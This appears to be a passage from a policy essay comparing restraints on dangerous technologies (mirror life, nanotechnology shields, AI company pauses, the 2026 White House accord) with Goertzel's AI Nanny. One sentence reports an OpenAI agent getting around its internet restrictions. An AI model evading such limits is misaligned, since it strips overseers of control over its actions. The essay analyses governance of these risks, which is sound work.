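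RAND argues that mirror life should be banned before anyone creates it, because there would be few reliable early signs and it might be too late to contain the organism once it existed (Homeland Security News Wire, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*). RAND also thinks secrecy would fail because the materials and skills are available worldwide, and that excluding China could provoke the competition everyone wants to avoid. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could lead to stronger government action.

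The restraint on mirror life is the most successful so far, but it requires people to give up very little. Chemists can make useful drugs from mirror molecules without making a mirror organism, so hardly anyone loses money by stopping. A ban on molecular factories or advanced AI would cost companies and governments huge sums. Even the restraint on mirror life may not last. Experts warned in late 2025 that other biological research could inadvertently make mirror life easier to create.

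### Defence in place of prohibition

Drexler expected that somebody would eventually build dangerous replicators, so in 1986 he proposed "active shields". These automated defences would work rather like white blood cells, finding and destroying hostile devices.

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper, that current arms monitoring would miss nanotechnology weapons. Nuclear programmes need large, distinctive equipment, some of it visible from space, but a few people in a small laboratory could make molecular weapons with general-purpose machines. Detecting such weapons would require monitoring as close as that of a surveillance state. Their argument is plausible for a finished molecular factory but less so for the years of work before it, which currently require rare microscopes and specialists.

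The paper compares three ways to monitor at that level. Governments could watch everybody, which invites abuse. Citizens could also watch the government, which would check abuse but destroy privacy. Peterson and colleagues prefer a decentralised network of automatic monitors that reveals nothing to any human unless it detects an agreed warning sign.

They describe ThinThread, an early attempt at the US National Security Agency, which encrypted data about individuals and let analysts read it only if a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled ThinThread shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked those protections. Such safeguards would be harder to remove from a network with many owners, because no single agency could remove them.

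Such a network would need computers that attackers cannot take over. Peterson and colleagues say most of the necessary techniques date from the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, which gives each program only the powers it needs. But the software industry has built a multi-trillion-dollar system on weaker foundations, and companies have little reason to replace them. Peterson and colleagues expect that even a major attack would mostly lead to more spending on familiar methods that do not work.

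Engineers could design the shield on computers long before anyone could build it. Peterson and colleagues want this done openly, with every country switching the shield on at the same time. But each side would also learn how to build weapons from the same design work. Peterson and colleagues see no simple answer to the risk that the first side able to build these weapons would attack, or that others would attack first out of fear.

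Once running, the shield would hold what they call "an effective monopoly of force" and take immediate physical action against any monitor that broke the rules. That makes it much closer to Goertzel's Nanny than the word "decentralised" suggests. It differs mainly in enforcing a short list of rules and in having no single mind in charge. These differences matter a great deal for the risk of abuse, but they help less with the problem of installing such a system among suspicious, nuclear-armed states.

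Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can be enough. Some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may be fairly cheap to use but too difficult to stop. Superintelligence might also make new technologies possible, such as advanced nanotechnology, and they think it very likely that at least one will be catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against. Even if defence eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage for a while. An active shield also wouldn't prevent brain enhancement, because enhancement is not an attack.

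### The attempts to slow AI in 2026

Several AI companies slowed down for a time in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a two-week pause in part of the company's training in August. In September, the Press Trust of India reported a wider pause after one of OpenAI's AI agents got around its internet restrictions. The same month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordinating the pace of progress, first within the industry and then worldwide.

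A company can pause within days without waiting for a treaty, but it can also resume whenever it likes, and its competitors need not stop.

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of these layers prevents a company from training a more capable model.

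The companies have since accepted some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said they would form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Congress may pass binding rules on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Proposals range from compulsory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes any law uncertain. An American law would also bind only those within US jurisdiction, so a ban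 would still need China's cooperation.

### How the options compare with a Nanny

| Option | What it covers | Who enforces it | Risk of abuse | How people could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement | Advanced AI, and emulation in part | The United States, China and their partners | Surveillance of researchers, dominance by two powers | The council can amend it, and members can leave |
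| Restraint by scientists | One kind of experiment at a time | Researchers, funders and national regulators | Low | Scientists resume the work |
| Active shield | Attacks with nanotechnology and perhaps diseases | An automated network with many owners | High if one party captures it | Difficult once it controls force |
| Company pauses and the accord | The models of the companies involved | Mostly the companies | Low, but companies may excuse themselves | A company changes its mind |
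| AI Nanny | Anything that threatens its goals | The Nanny | Extreme | Almost impossible before the handover |

Arrangements that people can easily reverse are also the easiest for a rival to break. The draft agreement is the best compromise for AI because it can be enforced but still lets people correct its mistakes. It would not need to cover every technology on the Nanny's list. Genetic enhancement is slow enough for national law and professional rules to handle for decades, but molecular factories would need their own treaty before anyone could build them.

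Goertzel's first premise is that people cannot in practice halt the exponential advance of technology. The Asilomar and mirror bacteria cases are consistent with this premise, since biology as a whole kept advancing. But his argument depends on a stronger claim, that people cannot hold back particular dangerous technologies, and these cases show that they sometimes can. The stronger claim is most plausible for AI, where the rewards are enormous and no binding international halt exists.

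His second premise, that destruction keeps getting easier, holds up almost entirely. Scher and colleagues rely on it when they predict that a given level of AI will need fewer and fewer chips, and Peterson and colleagues rely on it when they worry about small laboratories.

The third premise, that people are losing the ability to monitor technology, is the most doubtful. For AI, governments could monitor the large chip clusters now but have mostly not tried, and Goertzel could still turn out to be right if they wait too long. For nanotechnology, he is right about present arms monitoring, but the work is at such an early stage that governments have time to build a better monitoring system.
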